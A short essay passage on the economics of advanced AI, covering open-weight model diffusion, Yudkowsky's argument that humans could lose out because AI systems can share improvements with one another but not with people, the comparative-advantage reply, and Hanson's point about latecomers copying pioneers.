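Open-weight models spread capability much more widely, since anyone with suitable computers can run them without permission. But they are some months behind the leading closed models, and as calculated earlier, a lag of that length would matter more if progress sped up. Large models also need hardware that few households own.

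Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that most people could lose out even if AI systems shared every improvement with one another, because a new algorithm can be added to another AI but not to a human brain. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. Economists usually answer that trade benefits even a partner who is worse at everything. He replied that trade itself takes effort, and an AI would not hire a person if explaining the job took more effort than doing it.

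This argument is about wages, and people could still receive a share of the gains through taxes or by owning part of the companies, without competing with machines. Hanson's historical trend is less reassuring here, because latecomers to farming and industry did well by copying the pioneers. He attributes the fate of chimpanzees to their inability to copy humans or be useful enough to them. Although companies can copy one another's AI systems, their workers and customers cannot copy an AI's abilities into themselves.
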